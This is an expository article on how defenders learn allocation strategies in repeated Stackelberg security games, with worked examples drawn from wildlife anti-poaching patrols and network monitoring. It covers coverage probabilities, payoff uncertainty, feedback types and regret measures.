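# Learning defender strategies in repeated security games

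## The repeated game between a defender and unknown attackers

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few resources to protect everything of value, and attackers, who study the defences before choosing where to strike. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the first decade of the model's use, which began with police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and spread to air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and wildlife parks. In the standard approach, analysts estimate beforehand what the attackers value, and a program computes a patrol schedule from the estimate. In a repeated security game, the attacks continue, and the defender sees some of what happens and can use it to decide how to allocate resources next.

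Wildlife rangers work under these conditions. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, they search the ground near waterholes for snares, wire nooses that tighten around an animal's neck or foot. After rangers clear a valley, snares reappear there some weeks later. Appleton, Courtiol and colleagues estimate that the world has at most 286,000 rangers, one for every 72 square kilometres of protected land. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey that found one ranger per 167 square kilometres, and compares this with New York City's 28 police officers per square kilometre.

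A network security team has much the same problem as the rangers. It has a few analysts and monitoring tools to protect many servers and subnets (sections of a network). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* that an intruder who can at first probe only one subnet may later attack several critical machines at once. Rangers and analysts usually cannot tell who is behind an attack.

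### Targets, resources and coverage

A target is anything that an attacker can attack and a defender can protect, such as a square kilometre of park, a server or a subnet. A resource is anything the defender uses to protect targets, such as a ranger team, a guard or a monitoring tool. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource can protect together. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, take the idea from the US Federal Air Marshal Service, where a marshal who flies out must also fly back and so protects flights in pairs. A patrol route across several grid cells is also a schedule.

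A pure allocation (called a pure strategy in the literature) assigns every resource to a schedule, which determines which targets are protected that day. A randomized allocation (a mixed strategy) is a probability distribution over pure allocations, from which the defender draws afresh each day. The coverage probability of target i, written p_i, is the total probability of the pure allocations that protect it. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between an allocation that protects targets 1 and 2 and one that protects targets 2 and 3. Then p_1 = p_3 = 0.5 and p_2 = 1.

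The attacker's best choice depends only on the coverage probabilities, not on the mixture of placements behind them. Balcan, Blum and colleagues use this fact throughout *Commitment Without Regrets*. It greatly reduces the size of the problem. Ten guards who can each protect one of 100 targets have about 17 trillion possible placements, but 100 coverage probabilities are enough to work out what an attacker will do. With K such guards, each probability p_i must lie between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed K.

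Schedules make the limits less obvious. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a defender has two resources to protect four targets. One resource can protect targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4; the other can protect 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. Every combination covers one target twice and leaves another uncovered, so the four coverage probabilities always add up to 3 rather than 4.

The model so far treats protection as all or nothing, which suits a guard at a door better than a patrol in a forest. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) instead measures patrol effort in hours. Two teams that can each patrol for five hours a day have ten hours to divide across the park, and the longer they spend in one square kilometre, the more likely they are to find a hidden snare there.

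### Payoffs

Each side's payoff depends on which target the attacker chose and on whether a resource was protecting it. Before the day's draw, both sides can only work with expected payoffs. For an attack on target i these are

Defender: U_d(i) = p_i × (defender's payoff if covered) + (1 − p_i) × (defender's payoff if uncovered)

Attacker: U_a(i) = p_i × (attacker's payoff if covered) + (1 − p_i) × (attacker's payoff if uncovered)

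Both expressions are linear in p_i, so raising the coverage of a target from 10 to 20 per cent changes the expected payoff of an attack there by as much as raising it from 80 to 90 per cent. The only condition on the payoffs is that protecting the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. For a park in Uganda, Yang and colleagues derive a poacher's reward mainly from the density of animals in a cell, and set the penalty for being caught at a fixed fine plus an amount that grows with the distance travelled.

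A small example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender's payoff is −1 if an attack succeeds at either target and 0 otherwise. A successful attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B, and an attacker who is caught gets 0. If the guard tosses a fair coin each morning to choose which target to protect, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for attacking A and 0.5 for attacking B, while the defender expects to lose 0.5 in either case. The two sides' interests are opposed, but the game is not zero-sum, because a successful attack costs the defender the same at either target while the attacker gains more at A.

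### Commitment, best response and attacker type

In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees the move before acting. In the security version, the defender commits to a randomized allocation, and the attacker learns the probabilities but not the allocation drawn for that day. For example, a poacher may know that rangers visit a valley two days in ten without knowing which two.

Revealing one's strategy in this way can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game in which the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The leader earns more from a than from b whatever the follower does (1 against 0 if the follower plays c, 3 against 2 if the follower plays d). When both move at once, the follower foresees a and answers with c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits beforehand to playing a and b with equal probability, c and d are equally good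 for the follower, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses d. Shifting the probabilities very slightly towards b makes the follower strictly prefer d, so the leader need not rely on the follower to break the tie in the leader's favour.

The attacker chooses a best response, which is the target with the highest expected payoff under the current coverage probabilities. Against the guard who tosses a coin, that is A. To find it, attackers need to know the probabilities and their own payoffs, but not the defender's. The defender's task is harder because computing the best commitment, which the literature calls a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, requires knowing both sides' payoffs.

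Real attackers may not fit this model well, because some know less than the attackers in it and others know more. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that surveillance is costly and that an attacker may skip it, especially where the defender uses undercover officers. Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015) argue in *When Security Games Go Green* that poachers and illegal fishers rarely track patrols closely, and model them as responding to a weighted average of the current allocation and those of the last few rounds. Other attackers have inside information. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that wildlife rangers are well aware that some neighbouring villagers tell poachers when a patrol leaves and where it is patrolling. Randomizing doesn't protect against such tips, because they reveal the patrol drawn for that day.

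Defenders also face more than one type of attacker. A type specifies the attacker's payoffs at every target, both when the target is covered and when it is uncovered. Two attackers of the same type respond the same way to every allocation, so the defender can treat them as the same opponent. In *Playing games for security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues study Bayesian Stackelberg games, in which the defender is unsure which type it will face. Attackers of different types can also behave identically. An attacker who gains 30 at A and 10 at B is formally of a different type from one who gains 3 and 1, yet the two would choose the same target under every allocation of the guard.

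### One round of the game

The repeated game runs through the same four steps in every round.

1. The defender allocates. It sets the coverage probabilities, using whatever earlier rounds have revealed, and draws each day's placements from them. Yang and colleagues keep one allocation in force for a period such as a month, and a new round starts when the rangers change it.
2. The attackers learn the probabilities and attack. Balcan and colleagues have one attacker per round, whose type comes from a list that the defender knows, in an order that the defender does not know. Chen and colleagues let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets that each one hits all change from round to round.
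3. The defender observes. Depending on the setting it may learn the attacker's type, only the target, or only what patrols happened to find.
4. The defender updates its estimates or its allocation, and the next round begins.

Models of this kind commonly assume a myopic attacker, who maximizes the current round's payoff and ignores what the defender will learn from the attack. Yang and colleagues make this assumption about poachers. It is important because it lets the defender treat each attack as showing the attacker's true preference given the coverage probabilities in that round.

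The defender learns only in order to get a high total payoff over all the rounds. Xu and colleagues mention Bajo Madidi in the Bolivian Amazon, a national park since 2019, which suffers from illegal logging and has no patrol records that could help predict it. Rangers there have to gather information, but every patrol they make only for that purpose leaves a known trouble spot unwatched.

### Why attackers are hard to identify

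Nothing on a wire snare identifies the person who set it. *Snaring and wildlife wastage in Africa* (Denny, Coad and colleagues, 2025) describes hunters who make snares from fencing, bicycle parts or electrical wire and leave them unattended while they farm or fish. Rangers who find snares usually do not find the poacher. Yang and colleagues therefore divide poaching records into anonymous data, where only the snare is known, and identified data, where a captured poacher has confessed to setting snares at particular places. Identified records are far more informative because they link several choices to one person, but there are few of them.

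Arrests are too rare to fill the gap. The Sheldrick Wildlife Trust's *Anti-Poaching Report* (2026) for August lists 30,578 kilometres of patrols in Kenya and 59 arrests, about one for every 500 kilometres, and some of those arrests may not have been for snaring. *Using crime script analysis to understand wildlife poaching in Vietnam* describes snaring in the Annamite Mountains as carrying almost no risk of detection, and reports that the authorities can be reluctant to arrest poachers from minority or indigenous groups.

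Counting snares does not show how many people set them either. Denny and colleagues report 54,818 snares removed from Liwonde National Park in Malawi between 2015 and 2022, or about 100 for each of its 548 square kilometres. A commercial hunter commonly runs 60 to 100 snares at a time, and some run 500 or more, while many small farmers set just a few around their fields. A hundred snares may therefore belong to one hunter or to thirty households. Several groups may well use the same ground, because in much of Africa the state owns the wildlife and villages often have no legal way to keep outsiders away.

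On a network, the evidence can point to the wrong party. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Turn Cisco Routers Into Covert Network Gateways* that a group called Fire Ant took over routers, management machines and authentication systems to create hidden paths into other networks. An analyst in one of those networks who traces the connection back may arrive at a router that belongs to another victim. Identifying the attacker is even harder when several intruders act at once. Chen and colleagues note that the combined result generally does not show which types of attacker took part or how many targets each attacked.

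### Who attacked, what they want and how they decide

Investigators in the Fire Ant case named a group, but a defender can need to know an attacker's payoffs more than its name. Who attacked, what the attacker wants and how the attacker decides are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, partly because methods for learning in security games tend to leave one open and assume answers to the others. Balcan and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payoffs of every attacker type on the list and that every attacker best-responds, but the defender does not know which type comes next. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, begin with a single attacker who returns every round and always best-responds, but whose payoffs the defender does not know. Yang and colleagues take the poachers' payoffs from maps of animals and distances, and try to learn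 how much weight different poachers give to reward, penalty and the chance of meeting a patrol.

An attacker's gain seldom equals the defender's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a terrorist may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. According to Denny and colleagues, people may set snares to get food, earn income, keep animals off crops or livestock, or follow custom. A farmer guarding a maize field and a trader supplying a city market would rank the same square kilometres quite differently for snaring.

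Attackers with identical payoffs can behave differently, so a model also needs to describe how they decide. Many models replace the best response with a probability of attacking each target, which rises with the target's attractiveness and falls with its coverage. Attackers in these models usually, but not always, choose well. Attackers who act on out-of-date knowledge also depart from the best response.

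The game with one guard shows how these unknowns can be confused. The guard has chosen between A and B by tossing a fair coin for a month, and someone attacks B. An attacker with rewards of 3 at A and 1 at B should have attacked A, for an expected 1.5 instead of 0.5. The attack may have come from a different attacker, who prizes B. If there is only one attacker, the defender may have estimated the rewards wrongly, or the attacker may have chosen badly. The attacker may also have been acting on the previous month's probabilities. If the guard spent nine days in ten at A that month, an attack on A would have been worth 0.3 and an attack on B 0.9, which makes B the sensible choice. In that case, a defender who concludes that B is the more valuable target and posts the guard there permanently will leave A open just as the attacker starts responding to the coin toss and goes to A.

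## Computing a one-shot strategy and the information it needs

A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs and can count on the attacker to best-respond can compute its best randomized allocation before the first attack and keep to it. When a defender faces one attacker with unknown payoffs, it tries to learn that same allocation from experience.

### One linear program for each target

The defender's payoff does not change smoothly with the allocation. As the guard in the two-target game spends more time at A, the expected loss from an attack there shrinks, until the attacker loses interest in A and goes to B, where the guard now seldom is. The standard method, which Blum and colleagues set out for security games, gets around this jump by taking the targets one at a time. For each target i, the defender

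1. keeps only the allocations under which i is a best response, meaning that U_a(j) ≤ U_a(i) for every other target j;
2. finds, among those, the allocation with the highest U_d(i).

Both expected payoffs are linear in the coverage probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. If no allocation makes i a best response, the program has no solution and the defender drops that target. After trying every target, the defender keeps the solution with the highest payoff. With 100 targets and interchangeable guards, the defender solves at most 100 programs with 100 unknowns each. With schedules, the unknowns are the probabilities of the pure allocations, and there may be too many to write down.

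The game with one guard comes from *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019). Let p be the probability that the guard covers A, so the guard covers B with probability 1 − p. The attacker's expected payoff is 3(1 − p) for attacking A and p for attacking B.

For target A, the attacker must weakly prefer A, so 3(1 − p) ≥ p, which means p ≤ 3/4. The defender's payoff from an attack on A is −(1 − p), which is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals −1/4. For target B, the attacker must weakly prefer B, so p ≥ 3/4. The defender's payoff from an attack on B is −p, which is also highest at p = 3/4, where it equals −3/4. The solution for A is better, so the defender covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker goes to A and has an expected payoff of 3/4. This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and it halves the defender's expected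 loss compared with a guard who tosses a fair coin.

### Maximin, Nash equilibrium and the value of commitment

The coin toss is still the defender's maximin strategy, the allocation with the best guaranteed payoff. At (1/2, 1/2), the defender expects −1/2 whichever target is attacked, and any other allocation lowers its expected payoff at one of the targets. The defender needs to know only its own payoffs to find this strategy.

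If the two sides move at the same time, the attacker cannot see the probabilities, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. If the attacker always chose A, the defender would always guard A, and the attacker would then do better at B. In equilibrium the attacker therefore randomizes too. The guard covers A with probability 3/4, which makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker chooses each target half the time, so the defender gains nothing by moving the guard. The defender's expected payoff is 1/2 × (−1/4) + 1/2 × (−3/4) = −1/2.

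The Nash and Stackelberg allocations are identical, but the defender gets −1/2 under Nash and −1/4 under Stackelberg. The payoffs differ only because the attacker behaves differently. If the attacker can see the defender's probabilities, the defender can lower A's coverage slightly and the attacker will go to A, where the guard usually is. Commitment is therefore worth 1/4 per attack in this game, but only if the attacker can see the probabilities, since otherwise the adjustment has no effect.

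Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in any security game with one attack at a time, the defender's Nash allocations are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. This differs from maximin, which maximizes the defender's own worst-case payoff. In one of their examples, the attacker values three targets equally, and the defender has one guard and gains only by catching the attacker, with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 at the respective targets. To minimize the attacker's best payoff, the defender covers the three targets equally. The maximin strategy puts 6/11 of the coverage on the first target, where a capture is worth least, so that the defender's expected payoff is 6/11 whichever target is attacked.

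Maximin can also waste the guard. In another of their games, one target matters greatly to the defender, but the attacker would never choose it because he gets more from the other target even when that one is fully guarded. The maximin strategy posts the guard at the important target, so the attacker hits the other one and the defender loses 1. A defender who knew what the attacker wanted would guard the other target and lose nothing.

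### Why ties matter

At (3/4, 1/4) the attacker expects 3/4 from either target. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing A. If the attacker chose B, the defender's payoff would be −3/4 instead of −1/4.

The usual solution is to move the coverage slightly off the tie, in the direction that makes the attacker choose the target the defender prefers. If the guard covers A with probability 0.74, the attacker expects 0.78 at A and 0.74 at B, so he attacks A and the defender loses 0.26. An error of the same size in the other direction, to 0.76, makes the attacker choose B, and the defender loses 0.76.

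Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that such fragility is normal when a leader's best commitment is randomized. They draw the leader's payoffs at random from a continuous distribution and show that, with probability one, the best commitment either involves no randomization or leaves the follower another best response that hurts the leader. The theorem does not automatically apply to security games with many targets, because it lets every entry in the payoff table vary freely, while these games repeat the same few payoffs throughout the table. But ties are common in security games, as Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, because an algorithm that wastes no coverage on any target tends to leave several targets equally attractive.

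The defender has to judge how far to back away from the tie. Bulinski and colleagues warn that very close to it, an attacker who makes a small error, or accepts a small sacrifice, can do the defender great harm. At 0.70 the attacker expects 0.90 from A and 0.70 from B, so its preference for A is much clearer, but the defender's expected loss is 0.30 instead of 0.26.

With schedules, a small change in the allocation may not be enough to make the attacker strictly prefer the target the defender wants attacked. Guo and colleagues give a game with one resource, four targets and four schedules in which the strong Stackelberg equilibrium uses three of the schedules equally and gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker chooses target 2. Because the schedules overlap, no small change makes target 2 strictly the most attractive. Near that allocation, the defender can induce at most −2/3, whereas splitting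 almost evenly between the first and fourth schedules secures nearly −1/2. A defender who relied on the −1/3 figure would choose the worse allocation and might also buy too few resources. To avoid this, they propose the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which ranks allocations by the payoff the defender can induce. Existing methods for the strong Stackelberg equilibrium can compute it.

### Airports, flights and attackers who may not watch

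Korzhyk and colleagues date the use of ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport to 2007. The program chose where to place checkpoints and where dog teams would patrol the terminals. A similar program, IRIS, assigned air marshals to flights, and a later one scheduled ticket inspections on public transport.

All of these systems rest on the assumption that attackers learn the defender's probabilities. The evidence on this is mixed. Korzhyk and colleagues raise the objection that some attackers skip surveillance, but they also cite a terrorist manual showing that planners gather much of their information from public sources. In the economic literature they review, Bagwell argued in 1995 that a leader who commits to one fixed action can lose the benefit of committing if followers observe the action imperfectly, but later work found that a leader who commits to a randomized strategy keeps its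 advantage.

In many security games, though, the defender can choose an allocation without settling this question. Korzhyk and colleagues show that when each attacker hits one target and a resource may cover any part of its schedule, every strong Stackelberg allocation is also a Nash allocation. The airport checkpoints meet this condition because each resource protects a single target, but the air marshals don't because they must fly back as well as out.

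One of their small games shows what can go wrong. The defender has one resource, which can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in 3 or 4, and the defender much prefers an attack on 1 to an attack on 2. If the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, the defender should guard 3 and 4 half the time, because covering 1 and 2 more often would drive the attacker from 1 to 2. If the attacker can't observe it, guarding 3 and 4 has no benefit, so the defender should always guard 1 and 2.

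Such cases were rare in simulations where the attacker could hit only one target at a time. Each setting was tested on 1,000 random games with ten targets. The two models gave different results in fewer than 6 per cent of the single-attack games, but they often did so when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, as an intruder on a network often can.

The defender's payoffs can differ even when the two allocations are the same. In the game with one guard, the defender can cover A with probability 3/4 in either case, but its expected payoff falls from −1/4 to −1/2 if the attacker isn't watching and plays the equilibrium. An attacker who isn't watching and prefers B would lower it to −3/4, below the maximin guarantee. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest treating observation as a chance event with a known probability, while *Computing equilibria with partial commitment* studies defenders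 whose actions are only partly visible. Both approaches require the defender to know what the attacker can see, which may be as hard to find out as what the attacker wants.

### What a wrong payoff costs

The linear programs need the attacker's payoff at every target. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) observe in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* that these payoffs depend on expert judgements about lives, property and economic damage, and that the resulting strategies can be extremely sensitive to the payoff values.

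Suppose the defender in the game with one guard misjudges A's value to the attacker as v. The defender then sets the coverage of A at v/(1 + v), but the attacker responds according to the true value, which is 3.

| Estimated value of A | Coverage of A and B | Target attacked | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | A | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33 | A | −0.33 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.75, 0.25 | A, by the tie-break | −0.25 |
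| 4 | 0.80, 0.20 | B | −0.80 |

The defender loses 0.08 per attack if the estimate is too low by 1, and 0.55 if it is too high by 1. In the second case, the defender would have done better by choosing at random with equal probabilities.

The more harmful mistake is easy to notice, because the defender expects attacks on A and sees them at B instead. A defender who makes the less harmful mistake, thinking A is worth 2, expects attacks on A and gets them, so the records match the model month after month. The defender can discover this error only by guarding A more heavily and seeing whether the attacker still comes.

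### Planning for unknown payoffs without testing them

A defender who doubts its estimates can account for the uncertainty if it can list the possible attacker types and give each a probability. It then chooses the allocation with the highest average payoff, given that each type makes its own best response. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) calls the result a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium.

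Suppose A is worth either 2 or 3 to the attacker, and B is still worth 1. If the defender covers A with probability 2/3, both types attack A and the defender's expected loss is 1/3. Raising the coverage to 3/4 reduces the loss to 1/4 against the type that values A at 3, but the other type then attacks B, for a loss of 3/4. The defender should therefore choose the higher coverage only if it is more than five-sixths sure that A is worth 3.

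This calculation becomes hard as the list grows. With ten targets and five types there are 100,000 combinations of best responses, and the simplest method solves a linear program for each. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Paruchuri and colleagues developed an exact algorithm that made moderate cases practical, and ARMOR used it. Another weakness is the need for probabilities, which Nguyen and colleagues argue can be nearly as difficult to assess as the payoffs in counter-terrorism.

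Ranges are easier for experts to supply. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) studies a defender who knows only the lowest and highest possible values of each attacker payoff. For any allocation, the defender finds every target that could be the attacker's best response for some payoffs within the ranges, and judges the allocation by whichever of these targets is worst for the defender. If A is worth between 2 and 4, coverage of 0.66 on A leaves the attacker at least 0.68 from A and only 0.66 from B. The attacker will therefore choose A whatever its exact value, and the defender can count on an expected payoff of −0.34.

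Kiekintveld and colleagues find such allocations by guessing a payoff, checking whether the available resources can guarantee it, and raising or lowering the guess. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of targets, so the method suits very large games. In the example, the defender gets 0.09 less per attack than if it knew that A is worth 3. The guarantee holds only for values within the range. If A were worth only 1.5, the attacker would attack B and the defender would lose 0.66.

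When the ranges are wide, planning for the worst case can lead to odd decisions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a game with one resource and three targets, in which the defender knows almost nothing about how much the attacker values each target. An attack on target 1 gives the defender −6 if it is covered and −7 if not. Target 2 gives 5 or −6, and target 3 gives 3 or −5. The worst-case method always covers target 1 because the defender's payoffs are lowest there, even though covering it does the least good. If the attacker chooses target 2, the defender gets −6, when it could have had 5 by covering that target.

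They propose to minimize the maximum regret instead. Regret is the gap between the defender's result and the best it could have achieved had it known the attacker's payoffs, and the defender chooses the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. This gives coverage of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and cuts the maximum regret from 11 to 6.2. The guarantee is slightly weaker, since an attack on target 1 now gives −6.66 instead of −6. The calculation is also much harder. Their algorithm starts with a sample of possible payoffs, finds the best allocation for the sample, searches for the payoffs that give that allocation the most regret, adds them to the sample and repeats. The defender can also use regret to decide which payoffs to ask an expert about, namely those that could change the decision.

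A defender who trusts neither probabilities nor ranges can use maximin, which needs no information about the attacker. In the game with one guard, the defender gives up 1/4 per attack by doing so. Gan and colleagues note that the attacker can't supply false information to methods that don't gather information from it.

### How learning differs

A learning defender uses observations in place of some of the missing payoffs. It still needs to know its own payoffs and the possible allocations, and it must observe at least part of what happens in each round. Some methods also require a list of attacker types. The defender learns a rule for choosing each allocation based on the previous rounds, rather than a single fixed allocation.

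A simple rule for the game with one guard would start with the coin toss's 50% coverage of A, raise it by one percentage point each round until the attacker chooses B, then lower it by two points and keep it there. Against one myopic attacker who returns every round, coverage of A reaches 0.76 in the twenty-seventh round and settles at 0.74, without the defender estimating what A is worth. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) counts a commitment as ε-optimal if its expected payoff is within ε of the one-shot optimum. By that standard, covering A with probability 0.74 is 0.01-optimal.

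While learning, the defender loses about 10.5 over those 27 rounds. It would have lost 6.75 if it had known the payoffs and 13.5 if it had kept tossing a coin. An attacker who guesses how the defender's rule works can also attack B early on purpose, so that the defender stops raising A's coverage too soon.

Learning about the attacker sometimes harms the defender more than the information helps. Blum and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, in which the defender loses a large amount L if an attack on target 1 succeeds and only 1 if an attack on target 2 succeeds. The attacker values target 2 at 1 and is equally likely to value target 1 at 1 or 2. Covering target 1 with probability 2/3 keeps both types from attacking it, if ties are broken in the defender's favor. Using lower coverage for one round could reveal the type, but an attacker who values target 1 at 2 would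 then attack it, and the defender's expected loss would be at least L/3.

If L is 1,000, the defender loses about 166 on average by running the test. In return, the defender can use a better allocation if the attacker turns out to be the other type, which gains about 1/12 per round on average. It takes about 2,000 rounds to make up for that loss, or more than 160 years for rangers who change their allocation once a month.

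## Choosing what to observe and how to measure success

A network team that can move its monitoring tools every hour completes two thousand rounds in twelve weeks, while rangers take more than 160 years. Whether learning is worthwhile therefore depends on the defender's circumstances, as does the choice of algorithm. Before choosing an algorithm, the defender should establish what it will see after each round, whether attackers see its allocation before they act, whether it can list the attacker types it may face, and whether the same attacker keeps coming back. It must also decide how to measure success, because two common measures can favour different allocations.

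### What the defender sees after a round

With full-information feedback, the defender learns after each round which attacker type acted. Rangers get this feedback when they arrest a poacher and his confession shows which known type he is. A network team gets it when investigators match an intruder's tools to a group whose aims are known from past intrusions. Balcan and colleagues explain that this feedback is valuable because a defender who knows the attacker's type and payoffs can work out which target the attacker would have chosen under any other allocation. A single attack is therefore enough to score every allocation the defender might have used.

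With target-only feedback, the defender learns which target the attacker hit, but not who the attacker was. For example, a pilot can spot an elephant carcass with missing tusks whether or not rangers patrolled the area, and a ransom note appears on whichever server an intruder has encrypted.

With visited-target feedback, the defender sees only what happened at the targets it protected or patrolled. Rangers find snares only where they walk, and analysts notice an intruder quietly copying files only on the subnets they monitor. *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) studies a defender who has this kind of feedback and doesn't know the payoffs in advance. Feedback depends on the kind of attack as well as the defender's equipment, so the same rangers may have target-only feedback on elephants and visited-target feedback on snares.

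Suppose the game with one guard has two types of attacker. One gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and the other gains 1 at A and 3 at B. If the guard covers each target with probability 0.5, the first type attacks A and the second attacks B, so the guard can infer the type from the target attacked. If the guard covers A with probability 0.8, both types attack B, and the guard can tell them apart only with full-information feedback. With visited-target feedback, the guard would be at A on four days in five and see no attack.

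The defender can therefore choose some allocations to gain information. Balcan and colleagues' method for target-only feedback does this in a few randomly chosen rounds, and the defender needs to watch only one target in each. They suggest that this could help in parks, where patrols and drones can search only small areas at a time.

Names for these kinds of feedback vary. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls full-information feedback "type feedback" and target-only feedback "action feedback". Many papers call target-only feedback "bandit feedback", after the bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the outcome of the option chosen.

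### Whether attackers see the allocation first

Learning can undermine methods based on commitment, because attackers have no time to discover an allocation that the defender changes every day. Balcan and colleagues point to a learning rule that rarely changes its allocation. With full-information feedback, it keeps each one for a period on the order of 100 rounds in a game of 10,000, which gives attackers time to study it.

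Xu and colleagues instead have both sides move at the same time. The attack may depend on anything that happened in earlier rounds, but not on where the defender's resources are in the current round.

In some network problems, the order of moves matters less. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) model a defender who decides which messages, payments or logins to flag as attacks. The defender doesn't know the attacker's type but assigns a probability to each, and it limits its flagging because false alarms lower its payoff. The attacker gains what the defender loses on each attack, so the defender's equilibrium strategy maximizes its worst-case payoff, whether or not the attacker observes the strategy first.

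### Which attackers to expect

Like Balcan and colleagues, Personnat and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payoffs of every attacker type. Their defender faces several attackers in each round and has to learn only how often each type appears.

If the defender can't restrict the possible attacker types, Balcan and colleagues prove that no learning rule works against every sequence of attackers, even with full-information feedback. Their proof uses a game with one guard and three targets, in which the defender loses 1 if someone attacks target 1 or 3 and nothing if someone attacks target 2. The first attacker chooses target 2 only if the coverage of target 1 lies in a particular half of the range from 0 to 1. Each later attacker does so only if the coverage lies in a particular half of the previous attacker's range. The defender has to guess which half each time and guesses wrong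 half the time, so it loses 1/2 per round on average. Yet some allocation lies in all of these ranges, and a defender who had used it from the start would have lost nothing.

Real attackers are unlikely to be so finely tuned, but even a small number of types can be hard to learn about if the defender doesn't know their payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* gives a no-regret algorithm for a defender who sees the attacker's type after every round. It also constructs games for a defender who sees only which target was attacked. In these games, only a tiny set of allocations performs well, and all other allocations produce the same feedback, so the defender can't use it to narrow the search. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, total regret can reach the order of 2^64. A defender in this position may gain more from better ways of identifying attackers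 than from a better algorithm.

A single attacker who keeps returning is easier to learn about than a series of different attackers, because every attack reflects the same payoffs. However, a returning attacker also has a reason to mislead the defender. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who accept a worse target now to get better ones later. An attacker who comes only once gains nothing from this, so assuming that attackers are myopic suits a series of one-time attackers better than a resident poacher.

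### External regret and Stackelberg regret

Regret compares what the defender earned with what the best fixed allocation would have earned over the same rounds. The two main versions differ in what they assume the attackers would have done under that other allocation. Let p(t) be the coverage probabilities in round t, i(t) the target attacked, and U_d(i, p) the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target i under coverage p. Let b_t(p) be the target that the attacker in round t would choose under coverage p. With all sums running over rounds 1 to T,

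External regret = max over p of Σ U_d(i(t), p) − Σ U_d(i(t), p(t))

Stackelberg regret = max over p of Σ U_d(b_t(p), p) − Σ U_d(b_t(p(t)), p(t))

External regret keeps the attacks as they were. Stackelberg regret keeps the attackers but lets each of them respond to the other allocation.

In the game with one guard, suppose the defender tosses a coin each round to decide which target to guard, and the attacker, who gains 3 at A and 1 at B, attacks A every time. The defender's payoff is −1/2 per round. A guard who was always at A would have stopped every attack, so external regret is 1/2 per round. But the attacker would have responded by attacking B and succeeding every time. The best commitment, covering A with probability 3/4, yields −1/4 per round, so Stackelberg regret is 1/4 per round.

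The table shows both measures, per round, for four ways of defending against this attacker.

| Coverage of A | Target attacked | Defender's payoff | External regret | Stackelberg regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.74 | A | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | B | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Alternating just below and just above 0.75 | A and B in turn | about −0.50 | about 0 | about 0.25 |

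The alternating defender loses about 1/4 in the rounds when the attacker goes to A and 3/4 in the rounds when he goes to B, an average of about 1/2 per round. A guard posted permanently at either target would have missed half the attacks and also lost 1/2 per round, so the defender has no external regret. The alternating defender still loses nearly twice as much as a defender who stays at 0.74.

Against this attacker, the defender can't eliminate both kinds of regret. The attacker switches from A to B when A's coverage reaches 3/4, so if a fraction f of the attacks are on A, the defender loses at least f/4 + 3(1 − f)/4, or 3/4 − f/2, per round. A guard who always stayed at the better of the two targets would have lost the smaller of f and 1 − f. The defender can match that only if f = 1/2, and it then loses 1/2 per round, the same as if it chose a target by coin toss.

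Chen, Liu and Podimata prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) that the same conflict can arise in spam filtering. In their example, the defender chooses between two filters, A and B, and senders, including honest ones, alter their messages slightly to get past the one in use. Filter A misclassifies 20 per cent of the messages adapted to it, and B misclassifies 25 per cent of those adapted to it, so A is the better choice. But B would misclassify only 5 per cent of the messages adapted to A. A defender who uses A therefore has an external regret of 0.15 per message, while a defender who uses B has none.

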